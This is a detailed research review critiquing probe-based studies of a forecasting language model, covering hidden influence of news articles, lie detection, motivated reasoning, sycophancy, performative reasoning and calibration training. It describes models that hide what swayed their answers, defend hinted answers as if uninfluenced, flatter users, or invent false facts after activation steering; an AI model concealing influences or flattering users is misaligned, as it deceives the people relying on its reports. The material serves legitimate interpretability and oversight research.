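A probe can pick up such phrases if it reads the finished trace, but not if it reads only the prompt. The paper doesn't specify which the layer-20 probe read. It describes this probe as a variant of its main probe, which reads the whole trace, but it also says that the faithfulness experiments exploit probes' ability to give an estimate before the model commits to an answer. The AUROC doesn't settle the question, because probes that read only the prompt rank forecasts about as well as those that read the whole trace.

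If the probe does read late, the directions could often agree without any hidden influence. Suppose that no removal has any effect, and that across responses to the same prompt the probe's estimate and the stated probability have a correlation of $r$. If the forecast happens to shift by $z$ standard deviations, the probability that the probe moves the same way is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,z}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

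where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the errors are assumed to be normal. The table averages this over forecast shifts above 0.05, for responses whose stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.066, the level at which chance alone could explain every high-impact removal.

| Correlation between probe and stated probability on the same prompt | Directions that agree by chance |
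|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 91% |

A correlation of 0.5 would thus account for the 78.5% in the stealth cases. The paper doesn't report this correlation, but a sizable one is plausible for a late probe, because traces often contain a draft probability. Sarfati and colleagues could measure it using their ten rollouts for each test question.

The average shift of 0.065 isn't evidence of an effect by itself either, because it is an average of absolute values and would be above zero even if the probe's estimates varied only by chance. If the estimates for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages of two sets of three responses will differ by about 0.065 on average. The missing baseline is how much the probe's average estimate differs between two sets of responses to an unchanged prompt.

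Even if none of the shifts were due to chance, always guessing that the forecast fell might do nearly as well as the probe. Removing an article leaves the model with less evidence, which may usually lower both the stated probability and the probe's estimate. If the forecast fell in three quarters of the stealth cases, that guess would be right 75% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often it fell.

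### Why the probe moved less in the stealth cases

Sarfati and colleagues interpret the difference between 0.065 and 0.088 as a sign that the model processes stealth and faithful cases differently. They matched the cases on the size of the forecast shift, so the difference can't come from smaller shifts in the stealth cases.

The probe may also move less in stealth cases for two ordinary reasons. First, more of the forecast shifts in these cases may be due to chance, which would leave the probe less real change to respond to. Matching on the measured shift wouldn't correct for this. Second, the researchers defined stealth cases as those where the trace hardly changes, so a probe that reads the trace should move less in them. The second explanation counts against the lie-detector interpretation, because it would mean that part of the probe's signal comes from the visible text.

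### Comparing the probe with the text measure

The paper contrasts the probe's correlation of 0.565 with a correlation of 0.215 between changes in the reasoning text and changes in the forecast. But the 0.215 covers only the removals, while the 0.565 also covers the false articles.

Pooling two experiments can create a correlation that neither has alone. Suppose every false article moved both the probe and the forecast more than any removal did, but the two shifts were uncorrelated within each experiment. With the cases split 73% to 27%, the pooled rank correlation would be 3 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.6. This is an extreme case, since the real groups surely overlap, but the false articles did sway the forecast on most questions. A fair comparison would use the probe's correlation over the 1,303 removals alone, which the paper doesn't give.

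Another difference is that the probe learned from labeled rollouts, while the text measure is a fixed similarity score. That score has no direction, so it can't predict whether a forecast will rise or fall. The trained probe followed the forecast better than word overlap did, but a person or a trained classifier reading the same traces might also do much better than word overlap.

### An omission is not a lie

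*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI, defines lie detection as classifying whether a given statement is a lie for the model in question. EF-8B's probe instead estimates whether a forecast will prove correct, and the researchers look at how that estimate changes between two prompts. In a stealth case, the trace leaves out an article that mattered, but every sentence in the trace may be true and the model may have no tendency to conceal anything.

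The difference is clearest with the false articles, each of which points to a wrong answer. Suppose one leads EF-8B to switch from its own answer, given a probability of 0.4, to the false one, given 0.8. If the probe's estimate also rises, the directions agree and the case counts in the probe's favor. But a good estimate of correctness should have fallen, so the article moved both the probe's estimate and the model's in the wrong direction.

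The probe also gives only one number per prompt, so it can't identify which of five articles mattered. That requires removing the articles one at a time. Once the model has answered with and without an article, its stated probabilities already show whether the forecast moved, so the probe is useful only if it can measure the change with less noise or less compute.

Detecting actual lies is also difficult. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors. In separate experiments by Anthropic, asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, while probing for truth did worse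 than simple prompting and fine-tuning. This suggests that an easy baseline for forecasting would be to ask EF-8B, after it answers, which articles changed its forecast.

### Reading the probe before the reasoning

A probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt would resolve much of the uncertainty about EF-8B. It gives the same estimate for every response to a given prompt, so it can't follow random changes in the reasoning, and chance shifts in the forecast would agree with it only half the time. If the probe still matched the direction in 78.5% of the stealth cases, at least 57% of all the stealth shifts would have to be real rather than chance, since 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.785. The test should also check whether the probe predicts the direction better than always guessing "down".

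A prompt-only probe would take little compute, because the model only has to process each prompt once and doesn't write any reasoning. An analyst with five articles would need six passes, compared with the 84 full responses it could take to detect a shift of 0.05 in the stated probability. But the probe might respond to an article that ends up having no effect on the model's forecast, so the analyst should confirm large shifts with full responses.

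### Probes for motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's activations from before it starts reasoning, but they studied hints in multiple-choice questions, not news articles. They wanted to detect motivated reasoning, their term for when a model adopts a hinted answer and then defends it as if the hint had played no part.

They labeled each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without a hint. If the model chose B without the hint and the hint also suggests B, the response is "aligned". If the model chose A without the hint but switches to the suggested B, it is "motivated". If it keeps A, it is "resistant". Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end with the hinted answer.

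In this design, unlike in the EF-8B experiment, a late probe can't succeed just by detecting the model's final choice, because that choice matches the hint in both groups. For two kinds of hint, the expert's opinion and the "correct choice" tag, the researchers also excluded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to the third kind, an answer placed in the model's earlier turn.

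The probes were Recursive Feature Machines, nonlinear classifiers that repeatedly give more weight to the directions in the activations that most affect their predictions. The baseline was a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which received the prompt, the full trace, the answer and a description of the hint. Probes using activations from before any reasoning distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor. Probes using activations at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B. In a harder test that also included resistant responses, the early probes had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.82.

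Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. But accuracy was also high when the model didn't follow the hint, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't show that it determined the answer. Likewise, finding a trace of a news article in EF-8B's activations doesn't show that the article determined the forecast.

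Some of the probes' success may also come from detecting wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint. Its aligned answers are right 80% of the time. Its motivated answers are right only about 7% of the time if it is equally likely to switch to each of the other options, because a switch is correct only when the original answer was wrong and the hint points to the right one. A perfect detector of correctness would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87 without any information about the hint's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that hints toward the correct answer may work differently and leave this for later research.

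Mirtaheri and Belkin's results support the general idea that activations can reveal an influence that a reader of the trace would miss, and their design is stronger than the EF-8B experiment's. But they trained their probes on the influence itself, so their results don't show that a probe trained to predict correctness can do this for forecasts. They also consider it an open question whether the results extend beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

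For forecasting, the closer equivalent would be a probe trained to predict how much the forecast shifts in the removal experiment. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) does something similar for hints. It compares the probability that a model gives to the hinted answer with and without the hint, and trains a linear probe on labels from that comparison. The trained probe can then detect a hint's influence from a single pass on the hinted prompt. A forecasting version could flag a suspicious forecast without removing any articles, but its training labels would need to be far less noisy than averages of three responses.

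### A trained classifier that reads only the text

In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, GPT-5-nano had no training for its task, while the probes had thousands of labeled examples. A fairer baseline would learn from the same labels but use only the text. A common choice is a linear classifier with TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

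A text classifier can perform almost as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested how well both detect responses that agree with a user to please them. For Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier had AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, which were 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes'. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84, which were 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes'. The activations contained some extra information about sycophancy, but much of what the probes could detect was also in the wording.

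On unfamiliar questions, the text classifier can even do better. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues asked a reasoning model to judge moral dilemmas from Reddit, with and without a stated opinion from the user. They ran each version 50 times to see how much the opinion changed the answers, which gives much more reliable labels than a single pair of responses. The methods then had to tell from one trace whether the user's opinion had swayed the model or the model would have held that view anyway.

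Each method's score is the product of its success rates on the two kinds of case, so random guessing gets 0.25. On familiar moral dilemmas, linear probes scored 0.809 and a GPT-5.2 monitor given a few examples scored 0.825. When the task changed to spotting sarcasm, probes and monitors fell to chance on this measure, and TF-IDF declined least. AUROCs fell less than these scores, so the drop was partly due to cutoffs that were chosen on moral dilemmas and didn't suit sarcasm.

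Ivanova and colleagues also found that models were easier to sway when they were unsure. On the sarcasm task, a measure of uncertainty about the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 without using anything specific to sycophancy. EF-8B's forecasts may likewise move most on questions where the model is uncertain among several answers. A probe could then use that uncertainty to predict which forecasts will move a lot, without detecting the influence of the article that moved them.

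For EF-8B, someone could train a TF-IDF classifier to predict correctness from the traces of the same training rollouts, then apply it to the 1,792 pairs. If its estimates moved with the forecast as often as the probe's did, the traces would contain enough information to explain the result. Deleting every drafted probability from the traces would show how much depends on those numbers. In some stealth cases, the classifier might detect a change from "unlikely" to "likely" that the word-overlap score missed, which would mean the reasoning had reflected the evidence.

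### Changing the activations directly

To show whether the model uses the signal that a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Neither an early probe nor a text classifier can show this. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran this test on five small Gemma and Qwen models, using questions with two possible answers.

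They took the activations from just before the reasoning began and found the direction from the average for "no" answers to the average for "yes" answers. On questions the model had answered correctly, they then added a multiple of this direction to the activations at every token the model wrote, to push it toward the opposite answer. This flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the first.

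Pushing in random directions is an essential control because a hard enough push in any direction damages the model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing gets half of such questions wrong. The chosen direction always had a stronger effect than the random ones, especially in the larger models. After a successful push, the models often invented false facts to support the new answer, or stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The invented facts make it less likely that the push had simply disrupted the reasoning, since the models could still argue coherently for the new answer.

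In the forecasting experiment, the equivalent direction would be the difference between EF-8B's activations with and without the third article on Ukraine. Researchers could remove the article from the prompt, add this difference back to the activations, and sample new forecasts. If the average fell from 0.40 back to about 0.31, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the article would be influencing the forecasts through those activations. Researchers could also shift the activations along the correctness probe's direction to test whether the stated probability depends on it.

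A negative result would be harder to interpret. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, few answers flipped, whether they pushed the activations in the chosen direction or in random ones. EF-8B also reasons at length before it answers, so its answers might not flip even if the probe had found a signal that the model uses.

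## Is the forecast settled before the model reasons?

A forecasting-tuned model may write several paragraphs of reasoning and then give the same answer it would have given without them. Sarfati and colleagues tested how often Eternis-Forecaster 32B (EF-32B), a larger model from the same family as EF-8B, does this. On most questions, reasoning made little difference to the answer or the stated probability. It raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. However, EF-32B worked from a fixed prompt, and agents that search for news as they reason do change their forecasts.

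### Making the model answer at once

EF-32B normally reasons between an opening and a closing tag before it answers. To skip this step, the researchers end the prompt with an empty pair of reasoning tags and an opening answer tag, so the model must begin its answer immediately. For the Ukraine question, it would have to name a prime minister without writing any reasoning first. The model then states a probability for this forced answer as usual. The researchers collected ten forced and ten ordinary responses for each question in three sets.

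| Question set | Articles in the prompt | Correlation between stated probabilities | Forced answer equals the most common free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 test questions | usually five | 0.90 | 67% |
| 491 from Al Jazeera, late 2025 | usually five | 0.87 | 64% |
| 330 from Al Jazeera, early 2026 | none | 0.78 | 56% |

The correlations are rank correlations between the questions' average stated probabilities with and without reasoning. The two sets of averages were also at about the same level, so reasoning didn't make the model systematically more or less confident.

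A forced response has no reasoning text before the answer, so the chance of each possible answer can be calculated from the model's output probabilities in a single pass. These chances closely matched the sampled forced answers, with a correlation of 0.982. The calculation also included plausible answers that never appeared in 50 sampled responses. A forced answer takes between a fiftieth and a seventieth as much compute as a full response.

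### What reasoning changes

A gain of 1.9 points on the 302 test questions is about six more correct answers, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain was smaller on the Al Jazeera questions. If the average stated probability stays the same while accuracy rises by 1.9 points, reasoning can reduce the model's average overconfidence by at most 1.9 points.

The model stated similar probabilities with and without reasoning, even though its answers differed on a third of the test questions. For example, it may state about 0.3 for Shmyhal when forced to answer without reasoning and about 0.3 for Svyrydenko after reasoning. This suggests that the probability depends more on how hard the question looks than on the merits of the answer. However, the correlation uses averages over ten responses, so it doesn't show whether an unusual argument in one response changes that response's probability.

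Reasoning makes the model settle more firmly on one answer. On 67% of the test questions, the leading candidate had a higher output probability after a reasoning trace than in the forced pass. Some of this increase is expected, because a trace that ends by favoring Shmyhal makes his name the likely next word. Another trace on the same question could end by favoring someone else.

When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning on only 4% of questions and kept the same wrong answer on 72%. On the remaining 24%, it presumably gave a different wrong answer. The correct answer was usually missing from the forced pass's candidates, so the errors weren't simply a matter of choosing the wrong candidate.

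These percentages can't all describe the same comparison. EF-32B's forced answers are wrong on about two thirds of the test questions. For reasoning to improve accuracy overall, it must keep nearly all of the right answers. If it also kept 72% of the wrong ones, forced and free answers would match on about 80% of questions instead of 67%. The difference may arise because the 67% compares sampled answers, while the 4% and 72% come from output probabilities after a trace. Some mismatches may also be due to chance, since even two sets of ten ordinary responses to the same question can differ in their most common answer. The paper doesn't report how often two such sets agree.

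Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the reasoning does nothing. Someone who guesses that 17 × 6 is 102 and then works it out on paper gets the same answer twice, but the second answer still comes from the calculation. To show that an early decision controls the outcome, researchers have to interfere with it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this for models deciding whether to call a tool such as a search engine. A linear probe could often read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Sarfati and colleagues report no such test for forecasts, so their results show that EF-32B's answers are largely predictable before it reasons, but not that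 they are already decided.

### Reading, recalling and forecasting

Reasoning may change the forecast so little because it adds no evidence to the prompt. EF-8B was right about 90% of the time when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer and about 30% when they didn't. The gap was similar with the longer and shorter prompts.

The model needs little reasoning to pick out an answer that the passages favor, and reasoning can't supply a name that is missing from both the passages and the model's memory. In both cases, an answer forced before the model reasons should do about as well as a reasoned one. Reasoning should help most when the model has to combine clues in the prompt.

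Passages can mention the answer without giving away the outcome. An article from early June might list Svyrydenko among several ministers, and the model would still have to choose between them. But a success rate near 90% when they do mention it suggests that the passages usually point to the answer or that the matter is nearly settled, as when an organizer has already announced a venue. EF-8B also followed most of the invented articles in the false-evidence experiment. It apparently tends to adopt whatever answer the passages favor, which is closer to reading comprehension than to forecasting.

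But it can't have read most of its correct answers in the passages. Given those two success rates and an overall accuracy of about 37%, the passages must contain the answer to about 12% of questions, and those questions supply only a little over a quarter of its correct answers. EF-32B's forced and free answers also agreed on 56% of the early-2026 questions, which came with no articles.

Some of the other correct answers require only recall. One test question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and another is which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The search found no relevant articles for either. A model can answer the first by recalling that such cases usually begin at Westminster Magistrates' Court, and can narrow the second to two stadiums by recalling the clubs' home grounds. The Ukraine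 question requires more judgement, since several politicians could plausibly get the job. A quick answer can still be a real forecast if the model weighs those candidates sensibly.

### Measuring how spread out the answers are

The forced pass could also show which questions don't need reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues take the eight most probable answers from it and rescale their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1. They then calculate the Shannon entropy:

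$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

$H$ is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, when all eight are equally likely. The table shows worked examples for two invented distributions, one for the court question and one for the Ukraine question.

| Court question | $p$ | $-p\ln p$ | Ukraine question | $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster Magistrates' Court | 0.96 | 0.04 | Shmyhal | 0.30 | 0.36 |
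| Second court | 0.03 | 0.11 | Svyrydenko | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Third court | 0.01 | 0.05 | Third politician | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| | | | Fourth politician | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| | | | Fifth politician | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Entropy** | | **0.19** | **Entropy** | | **1.54** |

An entropy of 1.54 is equivalent to about 4.7 equally likely answers, since $e^{1.54}\approx 4.7$. The court question's entropy is equivalent to 1.2 answers.

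The measure can overstate the model's uncertainty if the model spells one answer in several ways. If the 0.96 for Westminster Magistrates' Court were split evenly between versions with and without the apostrophe, the entropy would rise from 0.19 to 0.86, although the model would be no less certain. The paper doesn't mention merging such variants. Rescaling can understate uncertainty because it ignores any probability outside the top eight.

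### Three groups of questions

The researchers divided the test questions into thirds by entropy and give two accuracy figures for each third.

| Entropy | Accuracy figures | Correct answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% and 56% | 16% |
| Middle third | 35% and 39% | – |
| Highest third | 9% and 13% | 5% |

The figures fit the overall gain of 1.9 points much better if reasoning lowers accuracy in the lowest third from 56% to 54%, since (−2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.0. The wording suggests instead that the first figure is the forced accuracy and the second is the accuracy after reasoning. Reasoning would then add 2, 4 and 4 points, an average of 3.3, and rounding could bring that down only to about 2.3. If reasoning does lower accuracy in the lowest third, skipping it on those questions would save tokens and might slightly improve the forecasts.

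Sarfati and colleagues' figures show a four-point gain from reasoning in both the middle and highest thirds, with the highest third starting from a much lower point. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning helps only in the middle third. Each third has about 100 questions, so each gain amounts to about four more correct answers and could be partly due to chance.

Accuracy differs much more clearly between the thirds, and is higher when the model's answers are concentrated than when they are spread out. Prompts that contain the correct answer explain only part of this difference. They make up 16% of the prompts in the lowest third, so even a perfect score on those questions would account for only 16 of the roughly 55 percentage points of accuracy there.

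### Deciding when to reason

The researchers trained a simple classifier to decide which questions need reasoning, using four features of the forced pass: the entropy, the leading answer's probability, its lead over the second answer, and the number of distinct answers. If the classifier's score is above a fixed cutoff, the model gives its forced answer. Otherwise, it reasons as usual. On held-out questions, this cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, depending on the question set, and accuracy stayed within about one point of that with full reasoning.

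This test is less demanding than it seems because reasoning adds only 1.9 points. Skipping it on a random 47% of the test questions would lose only about 0.9 points on average (0.47 × 1.9). The classifier did better than random choice in the paper's comparison, but one point is only three test questions. Someone willing to lose 1.9 points could skip reasoning on every question and save nearly all of the tokens. The classifier would be more valuable for a model that benefits more from reasoning.

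A version that used the stated probability to decide was less effective. A low stated probability signals a hard question, but reasoning may not help with it. The researchers propose searching for more evidence on high-entropy questions, but they haven't tested this.

*EntroCut* (2026) applies a similar idea while the model is reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the program adds a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer and measures the entropy of the next few tokens. If the entropy is low enough, the program ends the reasoning. A forecasting system could use this method to stop reasoning once the model had settled on an answer, without first predicting whether reasoning would help.

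### Exam questions and "Reasoning Theater"

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how soon two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The study isn't independent of the EF-32B experiment, since both come largely from Goodfire and share two authors, Boppana and Sarfati.

They cut each trace off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model read the text for signs of a decision. The probe predicted which option the model would choose, right or wrong, unlike the correctness probes for EF-8B.

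On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the second model could find a decision in the text. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They measured this by comparing how the accuracy of the probe and of the second model rose during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, where the answer emerged gradually in both the activations and the text. The contrast between the two datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

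The early gap on MMLU-Redux partly reflects how easy the questions are. A reader who knew the subject could often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice from the question alone, but the second model could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, an option meant to keep it from using its own knowledge. The word "performative" suggests an intention to mislead, which the experiment doesn't test.

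Some of the reasoning did change the model's answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the difference between the versions came up in the trace, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. In general, traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% had fewer than half as many reconsiderations and sudden realizations per step as the others.

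The probe could also be used to stop the model's reasoning early. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97%.

Reasoning seldom changes EF-32B's forecasts, just as it seldom changes DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux. But DeepSeek-R1 settles on its answers early because it can usually answer correctly without reasoning, whereas EF-32B is wrong about two thirds of the time. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on more than how hard the question is. A hard science problem contains what the model needs to work out the answer, while a hard forecasting question may depend on facts missing from the prompt or on decisions nobody has made yet.

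### How far the result applies

The forced answers may understate how well EF-32B can forecast without reasoning, because its forecasting training may not have included empty reasoning sections. Chandak and colleagues trained their forecaster in Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model always reasons before answering, and Eternis may have done the same. Boppana and colleagues suspect a similar problem with smaller models, whose final choices their probes predicted better than forced answers did. If the empty section makes EF-32B's forced answers worse, reasoning adds even less than 1.9 points.

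The experiment covers only one model, and the answers were only a few words long. Reasoning may matter more in forecasts that require a calculation or several linked estimates. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models forced to answer after the first steps of a reasoning chain were correct less than 5% of the time, and accuracy rose as the chain continued. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents choosing moves on a grid changed their preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically around the middle of the trace.

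In studies of other models, reasoning before predicting has had effects ranging from slightly negative to moderately positive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had models predict which research ideas would succeed. Qwen3's accuracy was about 5 points higher in its reasoning mode, and GPT-5 improved with a larger reasoning budget. But Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, was less accurate when asked to think first (27.4%, down from 30.0%). On ordinary forecasting questions, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that a prompt to think step by step improved the Brier score by 0.011, which wasn't statistically significant.

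### Agents that search while they reason

If missing evidence limits EF-32B, reasoning should be more useful when the model can search for more evidence. *WorldReasoner* (2026) compared six agent setups on 345 forecasting tasks and found that access to news from before the forecast date influenced accuracy most.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of new evidence by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents could search the archive and revise their forecasts on 330 questions from Al Jazeera. These are probably the same early-2026 questions used in the EF-32B experiment, since the source, period and number match. GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 24.8% when it received new articles each day and 17.9% when it didn't. In a separate test one day before each question resolved, searching freely gave about twice the accuracy of a single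 search for the question's title.

GPT-5.5 also became more accurate with more reasoning effort, up to the second-highest setting. It made many more searches and other tool calls at that setting, so the gain doesn't show that thinking alone helped. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) found that a GPT-5.4 agent that reasoned and searched also did markedly worse at low effort on 90 Polymarket questions. The paper's second system, which made the model break each forecast into explicit parts, depended less on the amount of reasoning.

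*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how searching changes individual forecasts. The agent updates a probability and a summary of the evidence at each step. On one question, five runs all began at 0.5 and then spread apart, with a standard deviation of 0.20, as their searches found different evidence. The initial 0.5 represents having no information, so it doesn't show what the model would have forecast before searching.

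Early forecasts can still make an agent's later forecasts worse, even when new evidence arrives. Goel and colleagues started several agents from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Most improved over the three months, but none reached the score for making no forecasts at all. The stronger agents beat that score when they started from their own forecasts. GPT-5.5 reached 31.2% accuracy when it researched each question from scratch the day before the question resolved, but only 24.8% when it revised earlier forecasts.

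None of these experiments separates the effect of finding evidence from the effect of reasoning about it. Researchers could separate them by forcing an agent to answer twice before its final forecast, once before it searches and once after it has collected its articles but before it reasons about them. The difference between the two forced answers would measure the effect of the new evidence, and the difference between the second forced answer and the final forecast would measure the effect of the reasoning.

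## Can a model be trained to state the confidence its activations carry?

On questions with known answers, models can learn to state a confidence that ranks their answers about as well as a probe does. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a forecasting-tuned model, although Sarfati and colleagues suggest doing so. They interpret EF-8B's overconfidence mainly as a failure to state a well-calibrated estimate that its activations already hold.

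### Information, use and report

This interpretation combines the claims that the activations contain information about whether a forecast will be correct, that the model uses this information when it states a probability, and that the model could learn to report this information.

The probes rank EF-8B's forecasts well above chance, which supports the claim that the activations carry relevant information. But this doesn't show that the activations contain a calibrated estimate, because the probe's probability scale comes from the outcomes used to train it.

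EF-8B's overconfidence may be a failure of self-knowledge, since knowing how often one is right is a large part of self-knowledge. Its stated probabilities rank forecasts as well as the probe does, but their scale is wrong, and the probe learned its scale from outcomes. The self-report interpretation fits GLM-4.5-Air better, because the probe of that model ranked forecasts better than the model's stated probabilities did.

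*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran and colleagues on whether models use such information. The experiments used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Kumaran and colleagues found that models store a confidence signal near the answer and retrieve it later when they state their confidence. The signal contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

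However, that signal may be about how firmly the model has settled on its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the stated number mainly reflects this commitment. A forecaster like this would give Shmyhal a high probability because it had settled on him, even if the evidence was weak. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal components that inflate stated confidence across several datasets. Intervening on them improved calibration, which supports the idea that some overconfidence arises when the model reports its confidence.

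*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in the activations that governs calibration is nearly at right angles to the one that governs stated confidence. This suggests that the two are separate, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because almost any two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine usually within about 0.02 of zero. Readings along two such directions can also still be correlated across questions.

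### Training on the probe's estimates

Researchers could test the claim about reporting directly by fine-tuning the model to state a probe's estimate. They would first train the probe on resolved questions, then have the model answer other questions and run the probe on each response. If EF-8B answers "Shmyhal" with a probability of 0.8 and the probe's estimate is 0.5, the training example would keep the reasoning and the answer but replace 0.8 with 0.5. After fine-tuning, they would measure the calibration and ranking of the model's stated probabilities on new questions, without using the probe.

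A simpler alternative is to train on the outcomes themselves. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this by applying a version of the Brier score to the confidence tokens, and it improved calibration error by up to 54.7% over the best competing method. But outcomes are noisy targets. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the outcome is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46, while a perfect probe would give 0.3 every time. The drawback of probe targets is that the model also learns the probe's errors. If the true chance is $q$ and the probe's estimate is $q+e$, squared-error training on the probe's estimate leads the model to state $q+e$, while training on outcomes leads it to state $q$ on average. Because the probe was also trained on outcomes, its targets add no new evidence and can only help the model make better use of the evidence already collected.

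Fine-tuning could reduce EF-8B's calibration error just by making it lower its high probabilities, which would be ordinary recalibration built into the weights. A lower error therefore wouldn't prove that the model had begun to report information it previously left out. A better test would be whether, among forecasts that the original model put at about 0.9, the fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to the correct ones than to the incorrect ones.

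### Results of probe-targeted fine-tuning

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) ran the test on eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Linear probes ranked the answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 for seven of the eight models.

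The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers. The figure can exceed 100% because a linear probe isn't an upper limit on what the whole model can compute. Averaged over six training runs per model, the AUROC was 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.801 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.771 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The ranking also worked on two unfamiliar sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

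Results were weaker at 70 billion parameters, where two-stage training closed 66% of the gap. That figure comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible confidence tokens, not from the number it writes. The paper reports ECE only after Platt scaling (0.042), which doesn't show that the model's own numbers were calibrated.

The paper argues that the original problem was routing, meaning that information about correctness existed but didn't reach the place where the model states its confidence. Patching activations there changed the confidence as expected, about equally well in both directions (91% and 89%), and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance.

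Among the forecasters, GLM-4.5-Air would be a better candidate for this method than EF-8B, which has no gap in ranking to close.

The choice of training examples can determine whether this training works. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its sampled answers agreed. The pre-registered version used only questions where the most common answer was correct. The paper reports that the resulting confidence targets were too uniform, and that AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding back the 893 of 2,000 questions where the most common answer was wrong made the method work, but this change wasn't pre-registered.

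The same study also trained a second model on the same targets, shuffled at random among the questions. Forecasting experiments should include this control. If the second model improves as much as the first, the first has only learned a more plausible spread of numbers.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used outcomes, without a probe, to train models to state their confidence twice. The first statement, made before reasoning, should match the share of the model's rollouts on that question that are correct. The second, made after the answer, should match whether that answer is correct. The models had 7 and 30 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

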